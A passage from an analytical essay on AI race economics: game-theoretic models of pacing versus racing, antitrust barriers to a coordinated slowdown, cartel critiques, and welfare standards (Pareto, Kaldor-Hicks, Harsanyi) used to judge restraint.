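- If it is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not. A firm that is ahead would gain by waiting at the threshold for a while, even if its rival never slowed down, because nobody is in danger until the rival catches up.

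The low range corresponds to deadlock and the middle range to a stag hunt. The blog post's model had a prisoner's dilemma between the two, but this model has none because each firm sees the other's speed and can respond at once. A firm that breaks away gains no lasting lead and only starts a mutual race, which is worth less to it than pacing.

A further result covers firms with different and more general profit functions, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Permanent pacing can then be an equilibrium if and only if each firm does at least as well under pacing as in a mutual race, at every level of capability they will pass through. The threat of racing forever after any violation is enough to sustain pacing. So when rivals can observe each other perfectly, the conditions under which pacing is better for both are nearly the same as those under which they can sustain it without outside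 enforcement.

A firm in the middle range still gains nothing by slowing down alone. In an example with the same α, β, r and g, the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, and racing is as costly as it would be with a constant hazard of 0.9. One firm starts slightly ahead. If that firm waits at the threshold until its rival catches up and the two then race, it gets 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

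Whether a slowdown benefits both firms also depends on how far behind safety work is when it starts. Suppose both firms are already above the threshold, so they must pause and live with the danger until safety work catches up. With a constant hazard of 7.5% a year, the formulas imply that both prefer pausing to racing only if catching up takes less than about ten months. With a hazard of 15% a year, the limit is about 2.3 years. A slowdown that would have made both firms better off at one date can therefore make both worse off a few years later, even at the same hazard.

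Anyone who speeds up safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms can then keep pace with the threshold while giving up less growth. If the threshold rose at a speed of 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. At a speed of 0.1, they would rise to 0.9 and 1.8.

### Deals that pay the firms more than pacing

Pacing can be Pareto-superior to racing without being Pareto-optimal for the firms. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for patient firms by constructing an agreement in which two firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. A firm's profit grows during its own turn and shrinks during its rival's. If α is greater than r + λ, profit during a turn grows faster than discounting and danger reduce its expected value, so a turn is worth waiting for. The agreement holds because any departure from it sets off a permanent race.

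This condition fails when r is 3, since α is only 2. It holds if r is 1.2 and λ is 0.6, with α, β and g as before. Racing is then worth 1.25 to each firm and pacing 1.43, while a suitable schedule of turns is worth more than 5. But when they take turns, the firms repeatedly cross the safety threshold, and in this example a disaster is certain to happen eventually, whereas it never happens under pacing.

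Even impatient firms can sometimes expect to do better than pacing if only one of them races. In the original example with r = 3 and a hazard of 0.6, a firm that races alone forever gets 0.625 and the firm that waits gets 0.217. If they tossed a coin for the right to race, each would expect 0.42 before the toss, compared with 0.40 from pacing and 0.38 from a mutual race. They would need some way to hold the loser to the result, but a merger or a side payment could have much the same effect. This advantage disappears when the hazard is above about 0.7.

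The firms can get these higher payoffs only by accepting danger that pacing avoids, so a deal they prefer may be worse for everyone else.

### Hidden progress and permanent stops

AI companies usually have more capable models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that a new model becomes visible, and begins to earn profits and create risk, only after a lag L. A firm that secretly races can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival will then race too, but too late to remove the lead.

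With a constant hazard and the original numbers, the lag has the following effect:

| Hazard (λ) | Longest lag at which pacing can last | If one unit of time is ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing cannot last at any lag | – |
| 0.55 | 0.04 | 5 months |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 2.7 years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6.1 years |
| 1 or more | Any lag | Any lag |

The lags in the last column look long because profits in the example grow slowly. If everything happened ten times as fast, the limits would be about three months for a hazard of 0.75 and about seven months for a hazard of 0.9.

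When the lag is longer than the limit, the prisoner's dilemma returns, because each firm expects to gain by cheating before the other can see it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten the lag, citing as an example METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. That is a reason to value the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan even before anyone has agreed to slow down.

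An earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), models what happens without any safety progress. It starts from a remark by Hassabis at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

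In this model, a firm that stops can never restart. Only pushing the frontier forward creates danger, so the danger ends when both firms stop, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have already built. With a constant hazard, a joint stop is worth 1/r and a race is worth 1/(r + λ − α + β), as before. Both firms gain from a joint stop if λ is greater than α − β. With α = 2 and β = 1, they gain if the hazard is above 1, which is twice the level needed for pacing when safety advances at half the speed of a race.

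Unlike pacing, stopping can be unstable even when both firms prefer it. If the hazard is between α − β and α (here, between 1 and 2), each firm would keep racing after the other had stopped, and the firm that stopped could not threaten to resume. Both therefore race forever, although both would be better off stopping. Fudenberg and Koh expect that letting firms restart would let them sustain an earlier stop by threatening to race. An agreement to slow down may therefore be more stable if each party can abandon it than if it is irrevocable, as long as violations are visible.

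A large shared gain doesn't guarantee agreement either. In another example (r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25), a joint stop is worth 10 to each firm and a race only 1.18, but each firm fears that the other is a type that will never stop. Suppose news of a stop takes an average of two units of time to arrive. The formulas imply that if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 9% and 17%, both stopping and racing are possible. Above 17%, two rational firms become less likely to race forever as that chance rises.

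Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make firms less able to stop together, though learning sooner still can reverse this. If each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, both can stop together when the news takes three units of time on average. When it takes one unit, each firm prefers to keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, so neither stops. When it takes half a unit, stopping is possible again, because a firm that stops first can count on a rational rival to respond quickly.

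### Why a worse catastrophe might not deter anyone

In these models, greater danger generally strengthens the case for restraint, because a higher hazard lowers the value of racing without changing the value of pacing along the threshold. The finance researcher David Tan reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where he describes a "suicide region" that grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

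Tan's players decide when to deploy an AGI worth V. Deployment costs I, and the AGI is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. In a winner-takes-all race, the payoffs are:

- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

The term containing D cancels out, so a player deploys as soon as V exceeds I/π. But the leader expects to gain only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. In the suicide region between these values, each player rushes to deploy at an expected loss because following would be worse.

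Suppose I is 10, π is 80% and D is 100. Players then deploy whenever V is above 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when V is above 37.5. If D rises to 1,000, players still deploy above 12.5, but the leader's expected value is positive only above 262.5. Tan correctly describes this as enlarging the conditions under which rational actors deploy despite negative value. The players' decisions don't change, but deployment now also has a negative expected value for the leader when V is between 37.5 and 262.5.

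D cancels out only because Tan assumes that if a player waits, its rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. He defends this assumption by saying that the race is already under way and that the rival's acceleration is the default. The result changes in his comparison with nuclear deterrence, where the player who waits survives. The trigger for acting then becomes (I + (1 − π)D)/π, or 37.5 in the example, and it rises with D, so fear of catastrophe works as a deterrent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a slowdown offers protection because the rival sees it and has its own reasons to slow down too.

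Tan's assumption explains why a player can't escape the race alone, but it doesn't count against the claim that both would gain by escaping together. Tan also assumes that the chance of safe deployment rises with the time t spent on safety research, as 1 − e^(−kt), where k is the speed of learning. Suppose an AGI is worth 30 and each player has an even chance of leading. If one deploys when the chance of safety is 80%, each player expects to lose 13. If both wait until it is 95%, which takes not quite twice as much total research time, each expects to gain 4.25, ignoring discounting. Joint delay is therefore a Pareto improvement before either player knows who will lead. A planner who added up both players' payoffs wouldn't deploy at 80% safety unless the AGI was worth at least 62.5.

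Tan accepts that reliable monitoring can restore caution while neither side is close to deployment, because a leader who knows that the rival can't deploy soon can put safety first. Near the end, however, a laggard who sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. Tan also finds that D no longer cancels out when a player thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. With D at 100, a player who expects 80% safety from its own system and 70% from its rival's will deploy at any positive V. In that case a worse catastrophe makes racing more attractive, especially for players who fear catastrophe and distrust the other side.

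### If safety work needs more capable models

Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same speed whether the firms race or pause. This assumption is plausible for work such as writing laws, building institutions or studying how existing models behave. It is less plausible for research that needs stronger models, either because the failures being studied don't appear in weaker ones or because researchers use the stronger models to do part of the work.

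In every row of the next table, safety advances at a speed of 0.5 during a race. Unlike in the original example, some or all of that progress comes from advances in capability and slows down when they do.

| Share of safety progress that comes from capability progress | Fastest safe pace | Value of pacing | Pacing beats racing above a hazard of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.33 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
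| All | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

If half of the progress in safety depends on capabilities, slowing down also slows safety work, so the firms must slow down further to stay at the threshold. If all of it does, the only safe pace is a complete stop, and the hazard needed to justify restraint doubles from 5% to 10% a year.

The case for restraint is even weaker if capability is already above the threshold, because a pause stops safety work while the dangerous systems remain. With a constant hazard, pausing forever is worth 1/(r + λ) and racing is worth 1/(r + λ − α + β), so both firms prefer to race no matter how high the hazard is. At a hazard of 1.5, pausing is worth 0.22 and racing is worth 0.29.

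Fudenberg and Koh make a similar point at the end of *Racing to Ruin*, where they consider a hazard that persists after firms stop. In that case, stopping protects a firm only from further increases in the hazard, so "a hazard that is severe but flat cannot stop the race." A uniformly higher hazard even prolongs the race, because it leaves firms with less future profit to protect. Restraint would still be worthwhile if each new generation of models added enough danger.

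Safety work could also depend so strongly on capability that faster development is safer. If every step in capability brought more than one step in safety, firms above the threshold could get below it by racing. A joint slowdown would then prolong the danger and leave both firms worse off than if they had raced.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) assumes the opposite, that the harms of a technology are at least as hard to mitigate at a larger scale. Scaling up slowly then gives people time to learn how dangerous the technology is and to develop safeguards while the problem is still manageable. If that is right, racing slows safety work down, and Fudenberg and Koh understate the value of restraint by assuming that safety work moves at a constant speed.

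Economists similarly disagree about whether learning about a technology's risks favors slower or faster adoption. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if it learns about the risks over time. It also finds that a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly if the damage is proportional to the productivity gains. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) assumes instead that regulators learn about harms from real-world use, and concludes that this generally favors faster adoption. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without putting AI on the market.

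Gans's argument holds for harms that societies can observe and then correct, but not for a disaster that leaves nobody able to learn from it. The argument is also about adoption, whereas mutual restraint limits the advance of capabilities. Companies could keep their most advanced models at the same level of capability for a year while hospitals, schools and businesses went on adopting them, and regulators would keep learning.

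None of these models measures how much safety work depends on capabilities. That dependence probably differs by field, and it affects when a slowdown is most valuable. If safety researchers need the next generation of AI systems to make progress, developers gain more by building that generation and then pausing than by pausing now. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's advice to save any pause for the final stages of development.

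## From the rivals' gain to humanity's gain

The payoffs in models of the race are the racers' own gains and losses. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a disaster's only effect is to end the two firms' profits, so the payoffs omit the harm to everyone else. A finding that pacing is better for "both" therefore applies only to the two firms. Economists have an old reason to be wary of such a finding, since cartels are their standard example of rivals who gain by holding back together.

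### Two sellers and their customers

In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot imagined two owners of mineral springs who sell to the same customers. Suppose the water costs nothing to bottle, customers buy 12 − p thousand bottles at a price of p dollars, and each owner sells either 3,000 or 4,000 bottles. The customers' gain is what the water is worth to them minus what they pay. All gains in the table are in thousands of dollars.

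| Outcome | Price | Owner A | Owner B | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sell 3,000 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| A sells 4,000, B sells 3,000 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 24.5 | 59.5 |
| Both sell 4,000 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

The owners face a prisoner's dilemma, and in a model that left out their customers, competition would look like a trap. If the owners escape it, they gain 2 each, but their customers lose 14. Antitrust law exists in large part to keep sellers competing.

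Once customers are counted, joint restriction is no longer Pareto-superior to competition. Competition isn't Pareto-superior to restriction either, because it would make the owners worse off.

Dasdan's paper on AI races has the same gap. Dasdan models firms that respond to rising productivity by expanding output, and finds conditions under which firms and workers would all be better off if every firm held back. But Dasdan assumes that the market's total revenue is fixed, so customers would pay the same amount for fewer goods if firms held back. Competition is therefore Pareto-inferior in this model only if "everyone" means firms and their workers.

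### The antitrust dispute

American law treats agreements of this kind severely. Felstead (2026) explained the legal problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, published in June after Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

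The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. A company that decides on its own to pause makes no agreement and runs little risk. A formal pact carries the most risk. A scheme in which each company signs a separate contract with a common auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses, falls in between. Felstead points out that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective would also prove to a court that an agreement exists. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter companies even from joint safety testing and sharing information.

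Amodei anticipated the problem in his September essay, where he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposal. Their complaint cites the July employees' statement as an earlier step. They argue that such an agreement makes their subscriptions worth less.

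The subscribers object to a private agreement among companies to slow down, not to a company that slows down alone or to companies that ask Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if such agreements controlled safety, so the suit doesn't rest on a belief that AI is harmless. It is mostly about who may decide on a slowdown. A subscriber would lose the same improvements whether a contract or a statute slowed the companies down, but a legislature, unlike a group of competitors, has to answer to subscribers. Felstead also considers a statute the cleanest solution, since a company that obeys a legal mandate is not conspiring with anyone.

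Subscribers do lose from a slowdown, but their loss is small compared with the danger. Suppose a slowdown makes a subscription worth $500 less over a year. US agencies assessing safety rules value small reductions in the risk of death at roughly $10 million per death avoided. At that rate, a subscriber gains overall if the slowdown cuts their own risk of dying by more than 1 in 20,000. Cournot's customers get no comparable benefit in return for the higher price.

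### Does restraint protect the incumbents?

A more serious charge is that the danger is an excuse. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2026) argued that the leading companies lose money on each new customer and more with each generation of models, so a halt would spare them the expense of a contest that none of them can risk leaving. Two days later, in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) added that the American giants would love to stop fighting each other and be protected from Chinese competitors. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they too wanted safety talks, on different terms.

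Investors have made similar complaints. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised the matter in July, before Amodei's proposal, when discussing limits on open models, which anyone can download and run. In *The Fight Over Open Source AI*, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discussed what would happen if a few companies dominated the field. Joe Lonsdale, who has invested in Anthropic, warned that the safety rules the company favors could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). An oligopoly would presumably benefit his stake in Anthropic, so his warning is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

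In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's premise that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. President Trump was suspicious of the companies' position for the opposite reason, asking in remarks quoted by Huamani why they would want regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

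If Doctorow is right about the companies' finances, they would gain from a joint slowdown even if AI carried no risk of catastrophe. That makes the Pareto claim more likely to be true of the companies, but it also makes their enthusiasm for a slowdown poor evidence that anyone else would gain. Amodei invites this suspicion by writing that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That reassures a rival who fears falling behind, but a cartel could offer its members the same thing.

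A limit on the most advanced models is nevertheless an odd tool for a cartel. It binds the leaders first and lets weaker companies catch up, and companies with equally good products usually have to compete harder on price. The critics have a better case against terms that would keep others from catching up, such as restrictions on open models or licences that only large companies can afford. Anthropic has a safety reason to want some terms like these. In a passage that Felstead quotes, it warned that a slowdown that "lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. A rule written for that purpose could also protect Anthropic's profits. Outsiders would have to judge the rule by its effects, because its supporters' motives would be hard to establish.

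### The harm that racers do not pay for

The strongest reply to the cartel charge is that competition between AI developers may harm outsiders as well as serve them. Suppose the two springs share a fragile water source. If the owners sell 8,000 bottles instead of 6,000, they add a 5% chance of ruining the town's water supply, which would cost their customers 400. The customers' expected loss from that danger is 20, while the higher price under the agreement costs them only 14. The agreement now gives them an expected gain of 6, so it is better ex ante for both owners and customers. The owners' payoffs haven't changed, so they would want the agreement just as much without the danger.

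Economists call such a harm an externality because it falls on people who have no say in the decision that causes it. Felstead describes the risks of frontier AI as "catastrophic, diffuse, and borne largely by people who are not parties to any transaction". Courts can make a company pay for ordinary damage, which gives it a reason to be careful. But no company can pay more than it is worth, and a large enough catastrophe would leave no court to order payment.

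Bearing even a small share of society's losses would change what the racers prefer. In Fudenberg and Koh's first example, the firms do better by pacing than by racing only when the hazard of racing exceeds 5% a year. That threshold would fall to about 1.8% if a disaster also cost each firm ten years of its initial profits, and to about 0.3% if it cost each a hundred years' worth. The deaths of billions of people would be a far greater loss than either. So if an AI catastrophe is a real possibility, calculations based on profits alone greatly understate the case for restraint, although they also omit what outsiders would gain from faster progress.

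Courts may not accept this reasoning. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called the defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", as Felstead recounts. The Court's position is sensible if most groups of sellers who cite public safety are protecting their income, but it gives little evidence about whether the engineers, or the AI companies, are right about the danger.

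### The Pareto test applied to everyone

Advocates who say a slowdown is better for everyone usually mean more people than developers and their customers. Taken literally, the claim has to hold for every one of the world's more than eight billion people.

Suppose racing would produce a cure for some cancer in 2030, and a joint slowdown would delay it until 2032. A patient who dies of that cancer in 2031 is worse off because of the slowdown. The slowdown therefore fails the Pareto test, no matter how many other people it saved or how much it reduced the danger. The patient may be worse off even if racing would have ended in disaster. If the disaster would have come in 2040, racing would still have given her nine more years.

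A slowdown that delays even one life-saving treatment therefore cannot be strictly Pareto superior ex post, because a single death caused by the delay is enough to fail the test. How many people would die because of a delay is a separate and disputed question.

Racing fails the same test. If it ends in catastrophe, it is worse for almost everyone. If it goes well, it is still worse for an illustrator who would have kept her job for two more years under a slowdown. Neither policy is Pareto-superior to the other, so if they are the only two options, both are Pareto-optimal. Most public policies also leave someone worse off than the alternative would. Because of a speed limit on a mountain road, an occasional passenger reaches the hospital too late and dies, but nobody concludes that speed limits are a mistake.

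Pareto optimality is a weak reason to favor a policy. The economist Amartya Sen, in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), wrote that a society can be Pareto-optimal and still be "perfectly disgusting". If some people live in luxury while others starve, the arrangement is Pareto-optimal as long as the starving can't be fed without taking something from the rich. Sen remarked that if stopping the fire would have made Nero feel worse off, letting him burn Rome was Pareto-optimal. The cartel in the table above is also Pareto-optimal, so long as customers can't pay the owners to compete. A future in which one country won the AI race and permanently subjugated the rest would be Pareto-optimal too, if the victors enjoyed their dominance.

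For humanity as a whole, then, Pareto superiority is too strict a standard to support restraint, and Pareto optimality is too weak. Advocates can still defend a version of their claim if they use a standard that allows some people to lose, or one that judges people's prospects before anyone knows who will lose.

### Judging by prospects

One way to defend the claim is to interpret it as saying that restraint improves each person's expected welfare. Suppose that racing carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone at once, and that a slowdown would reduce this to 4%. Without a catastrophe, a healthy person has 60 years left to live. A patient has 30 years left if racing delivers a cure in time, but only one year if there is a slowdown.

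| | Expected years under racing | Expected years under restraint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 54 | 57.6 | +3.6 |
| Patient | 27 | 0.96 | −26.04 |

Suppose first that nobody yet knows who will be a patient, and that everyone has a 1% chance of becoming one. Each person then expects 53.7 years under racing and 57.0 under restraint. Restraint is Pareto-superior ex ante, even though some people will certainly die because of it. It remains so as long as the chance of being a patient is below about 12%. Each person weighs only their own two prospects, so the argument doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's.

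It does require people to be ignorant of their own health, and many are not. A woman who already has the diagnosis knows that she is the patient, and the slowdown reduces her life expectancy by about 26 years. If the population includes even one such person, restraint is no longer Pareto-superior, even ex ante. An advocate can correctly reply that the slowdown would have improved her prospects too, as judged before she fell ill, but this reply appeals to what she would once have accepted instead of what she has reason to want now.

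The reply works better for a rule adopted well in advance. If a legislature decides today that developers must slow down when models reach some future level of capability, few of the people who will be waiting for a cure at that point know yet that they will need one. The July signatories' request for an option to slow down is easier to defend on these grounds than an immediate slowdown. But some people already have slow, incurable diseases and know that they need a cure as soon as possible.

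### Compensation that nobody has to pay

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser standard. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. If they did pay in full, the change would be a Pareto improvement.

The test correctly rejects the mineral springs cartel. Under joint restriction, the owners gain 4 in total and their customers lose 14, so the owners couldn't compensate them. With the fragile water source, everybody gains, so nobody needs compensation.

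It also allows a rough calculation for AI. At $10 million per death avoided, a slowdown that cut each person's risk of dying by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10,000 to an average American, or about $3.4 trillion to the country, a little over a tenth of a year's economic output. By this estimate, Americans should accept the slowdown if their total losses from it, including lives that faster medical progress would have saved, were worth less than $3.4 trillion.

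Kaldor and Hicks wanted to avoid comparing one person's welfare with another's, which many economists of their time thought unscientific, so their test compares sums of money. But a rich person will pay more than a poor one to avoid the same danger. If the test covers the whole world, a risk to an American therefore counts for many times as much as an equal risk to a Nigerian farmer. Most of the measured value of a slowdown that protected both would come from protecting the American.

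Deaths create another difficulty for the test. The patient in the example might refuse any sum to give up the cure, and then moving from racing to restraint would fail the test. But if restraint were already in force, she could offer no more than she owns to have it lifted, and the healthy majority would want far more than that to accept the extra danger. Moving from restraint to racing would then fail too, so the test favors whichever policy is already in place. Cost-benefit analysts avoid this problem by valuing small risks to many people instead of the deaths of known individuals, which again assumes that nobody knows who the patients are.

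Tibor Scitovsky found the opposite problem in 1941. A change can pass the test, and then reversing it can pass too. The following table uses invented payoffs for developers and the public. Higher numbers are better for the group in that column, and the example doesn't require comparing the columns.

| | Developers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, with no transfers | 6 | 2 |
| Racing, with money moved to the public | 3 | 7 |
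| Restraint, with no transfers | 2 | 6 |
| Restraint, with money moved to developers | 7 | 3 |

Restraint passes the test if the two sides start from racing, since with suitable transfers it would give them 7 and 3 instead of 6 and 2. But racing also passes if they start from restraint, since with transfers it could give them 3 and 7 instead of 2 and 6. Both can pass because the monetary value of what a policy produces depends on who has money to spend. Cheap AI services may be worth most when the public is well off, while protection from a small risk may be worth most when wealth is concentrated among people who will pay a lot for it.

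Scitovsky proposed requiring that a change pass the test and that undoing it fail. Under that rule, neither racing nor restraint would count as better in a case like this one. Such cases could arise with AI, since a race that made a few companies or one country enormously rich could change the distribution of wealth enough for the test to approve a move in either direction. The danger is smaller when a policy changes the distribution little.

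Developers and governments could also provide some actual compensation. They could combine a slowdown in capabilities with money for medical research and faster clinical trials, and give hospitals priority in using existing models. These measures would not provide a cure that depends on a more capable model, but they would reduce the number of patients who need one. The remaining patients would have received some compensation, rather than only an assurance that others could have compensated them.

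### Choosing without knowing who you are

The economist John Harsanyi was willing to compare people's welfare directly. In 1953 he proposed that a moral judgment is the choice a person would make if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. He argued that a rational person in that position would choose the policy with the highest average expected welfare.

In the example, with one patient for every 99 healthy people, people average 57.0 expected years with restraint and 53.7 without it. These figures are the same as when nobody knew who would fall ill, but now the woman with the diagnosis knows what she will lose. Restraint is still bad for her, but if she judges it as if she might have been anyone, as Harsanyi's argument requires, the benefit to the other 99 outweighs her loss.

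Harsanyi also proved in 1955 that society must rank policies by a weighted sum of individual utilities if two conditions hold. Each individual's preferences, and society's as well, must obey the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and society must be indifferent between two policies whenever every individual is. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. To give everyone's welfare equal weight, one has to measure it on a common scale, and the example does this by treating a year of life as equally good for everyone. The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to catastrophe, which people plainly don't.

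Sen and later John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities need not measure welfare. The utilities represent how people choose between gambles, and a cautious person and a bold one may choose differently even if they would benefit equally from a long life. John Rawls had a more basic objection. He thought that adding up gains and losses treats humanity like a single person who accepts a loss today for a gain tomorrow, when in fact one person suffers the loss and others get the gain.

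### Adding up welfare, or giving priority to the worse off

A social welfare function makes such judgments explicit by combining everyone's welfare into a single number, which can be used to rank any two policies. Some comparison of welfare between people is hard to avoid. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule based only on individuals' separate rankings of three or more options can produce a consistent collective ranking while meeting a few modest conditions.

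The simplest function is a sum. Others give priority to the worse off, so that an extra year of life counts for more if it goes to someone who would otherwise have few. One such function adds up the square roots of people's remaining years, so going from one year to four counts for as much as going from 49 to 64.

The rules differ in how many patients they allow a slowdown to sacrifice. For each rule, the table shows the largest share of the population that these patients can make up before racing becomes the better policy, given the survival odds used above.

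| Rule | Restraint is better if patients make up less than |
|---|---|
| Sum of expected years | 12.1% |
| Expected sum of square roots of the years each person lives | 10.5% |
| Sum of square roots of each person's expected years | 5.4% |
| Prospects of the worst-off person | Racing is better if there is even one patient |

The two middle rules both give priority to the worse off, but one identifies them by how long they turn out to live and the other by their prospects beforehand. Under the first, a catastrophe makes everyone equally badly off. Under the second, the patient is much worse off than anyone else, so her claim counts for more. The last rule takes priority for the worse off to the extreme, so that a single patient outweighs any number of healthy people, as if she had a veto.

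The benefit of the slowdown matters as much as the choice of rule. If the slowdown reduced the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, the sum would favor restraint only when patients made up less than 2.2% of the population. If it didn't reduce the risk at all, every rule in the table would favor racing whenever there was at least one patient to save.

Giving priority to the worse off weakens the case for restraint in this example because the patients are the worst-off people and all of them get the cure. In reality, the first AI-designed treatments may go to patients in rich countries, as many expensive new drugs do. A poor farmer with the same disease would then gain nothing from two years of faster progress but would still share the risk of catastrophe. In that case, giving priority to the worse off would strengthen the case for restraint.

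## Disagreement about the risk and about who would win

AI developers and governments, unlike the people in Harsanyi's theorem, disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and several of them may each think they are likely to win a race. The value of a race then depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it, and two rivals can both expect to gain from a race that will leave at least one of them worse off on average.

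### Three kinds of disagreement

The earlier payoff model is enough to show this, with W = 10, L = 2, D = 100 and a 5% risk of catastrophe. A side that thinks it has a chance q of winning a mutual race expects:

0.95 × (10q − 2(1 − q)) − 5 = 11.4q − 6.9

Restraint is worth 0, so a side prefers racing if it thinks its chance of winning is above 60.5%. The table gives each side's estimate of what a mutual race is worth to it.

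| Case | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Two optimists: each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Clear favorite: both know that A has an 80% chance of winning | +2.2 | −4.6 |
| Disputed danger: the odds are even, but A puts the risk at 5% and B at 2% | −1.2 | +1.9 |

The two optimists both prefer racing, so by their own expectations mutual racing is Pareto-superior to restraint. But the chances of winning they give themselves add up to 160%. Under any single set of odds, the two values sum to −2.4, so at least one side is mistaken. With realistic even odds, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, but overconfidence turns it into a deadlock. Payments can't resolve it, because each side would want at least 2.2 to stop and neither would pay anything.

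The clear favorite, A, isn't mistaken. Restraint would leave A 2.2 worse off than racing and B 4.6 better off, so it is not Pareto-superior. A deal is possible if B can compensate A. For example, if B agreed to a concession that raised A's payoff under restraint by 3 and lowered its own by 3, A would get 3 instead of the 2.2 it gets from racing, and B would get −3 instead of −4.6.

When A and B disagree about the danger, only A thinks restraint is worthwhile. A would pay up to 1.2 for it and B would want at least 1.9, so they can't agree on a price. If A put the risk at 15%, it would pay up to 11.6, and they could easily reach a deal. A large disagreement about the danger can therefore make a deal easier to reach than a small one, if the more worried side has something to offer.

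### Agreement for contradictory reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin asked whether an outside observer should endorse whatever everyone prefers. He imagined a poor country deciding whether to accept a bridge to a richer, fast-modernizing neighbor. Some of its people want their old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to destroy it. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thought an international organization should not treat this as a reason to pay for it. He called such agreement spurious unanimity, because people disagree about both what is likely and what is desirable, and the two disagreements cancel out.

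In the same way, the two optimists agree on racing because each wants to win and thinks it will. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, gave an even closer parallel. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and death at −5, and each thinks he has at least an 85% chance of winning. One always wins and the other dies, for a total of −4, so the duel can't be a good prospect for both.

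Mongin argues that an observer's reasons should come from the reasons of the people concerned, and here those reasons conflict. This defeats the claim that a government should permit the race because both racers want it. It doesn't show that the government should stop them, since Mongin says the observer isn't committed to the opposite preference either. Gilboa and his co-authors likewise did not argue that the duel should not take place.

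Supporters of restraint can also agree only because their beliefs conflict. A leading developer may welcome a slowdown because it expects to keep its lead, while one that is behind may welcome it because it expects to catch up. They can't both be right, so their agreement alone doesn't show that both would gain.

Reaching a verdict in such cases requires probabilities for society as a whole. Gilboa and colleagues proposed deferring to unanimous preferences only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. They proved that, under this rule, society's probabilities must be a weighted combination of individuals' probabilities, and its utilities a weighted combination of individuals' utilities. Any such combination of the two optimists' probabilities leaves the risk at 5%. If both sides' payoffs count equally, the payoffs from racing total −2.4 however their odds are weighted, so restraint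 is better.

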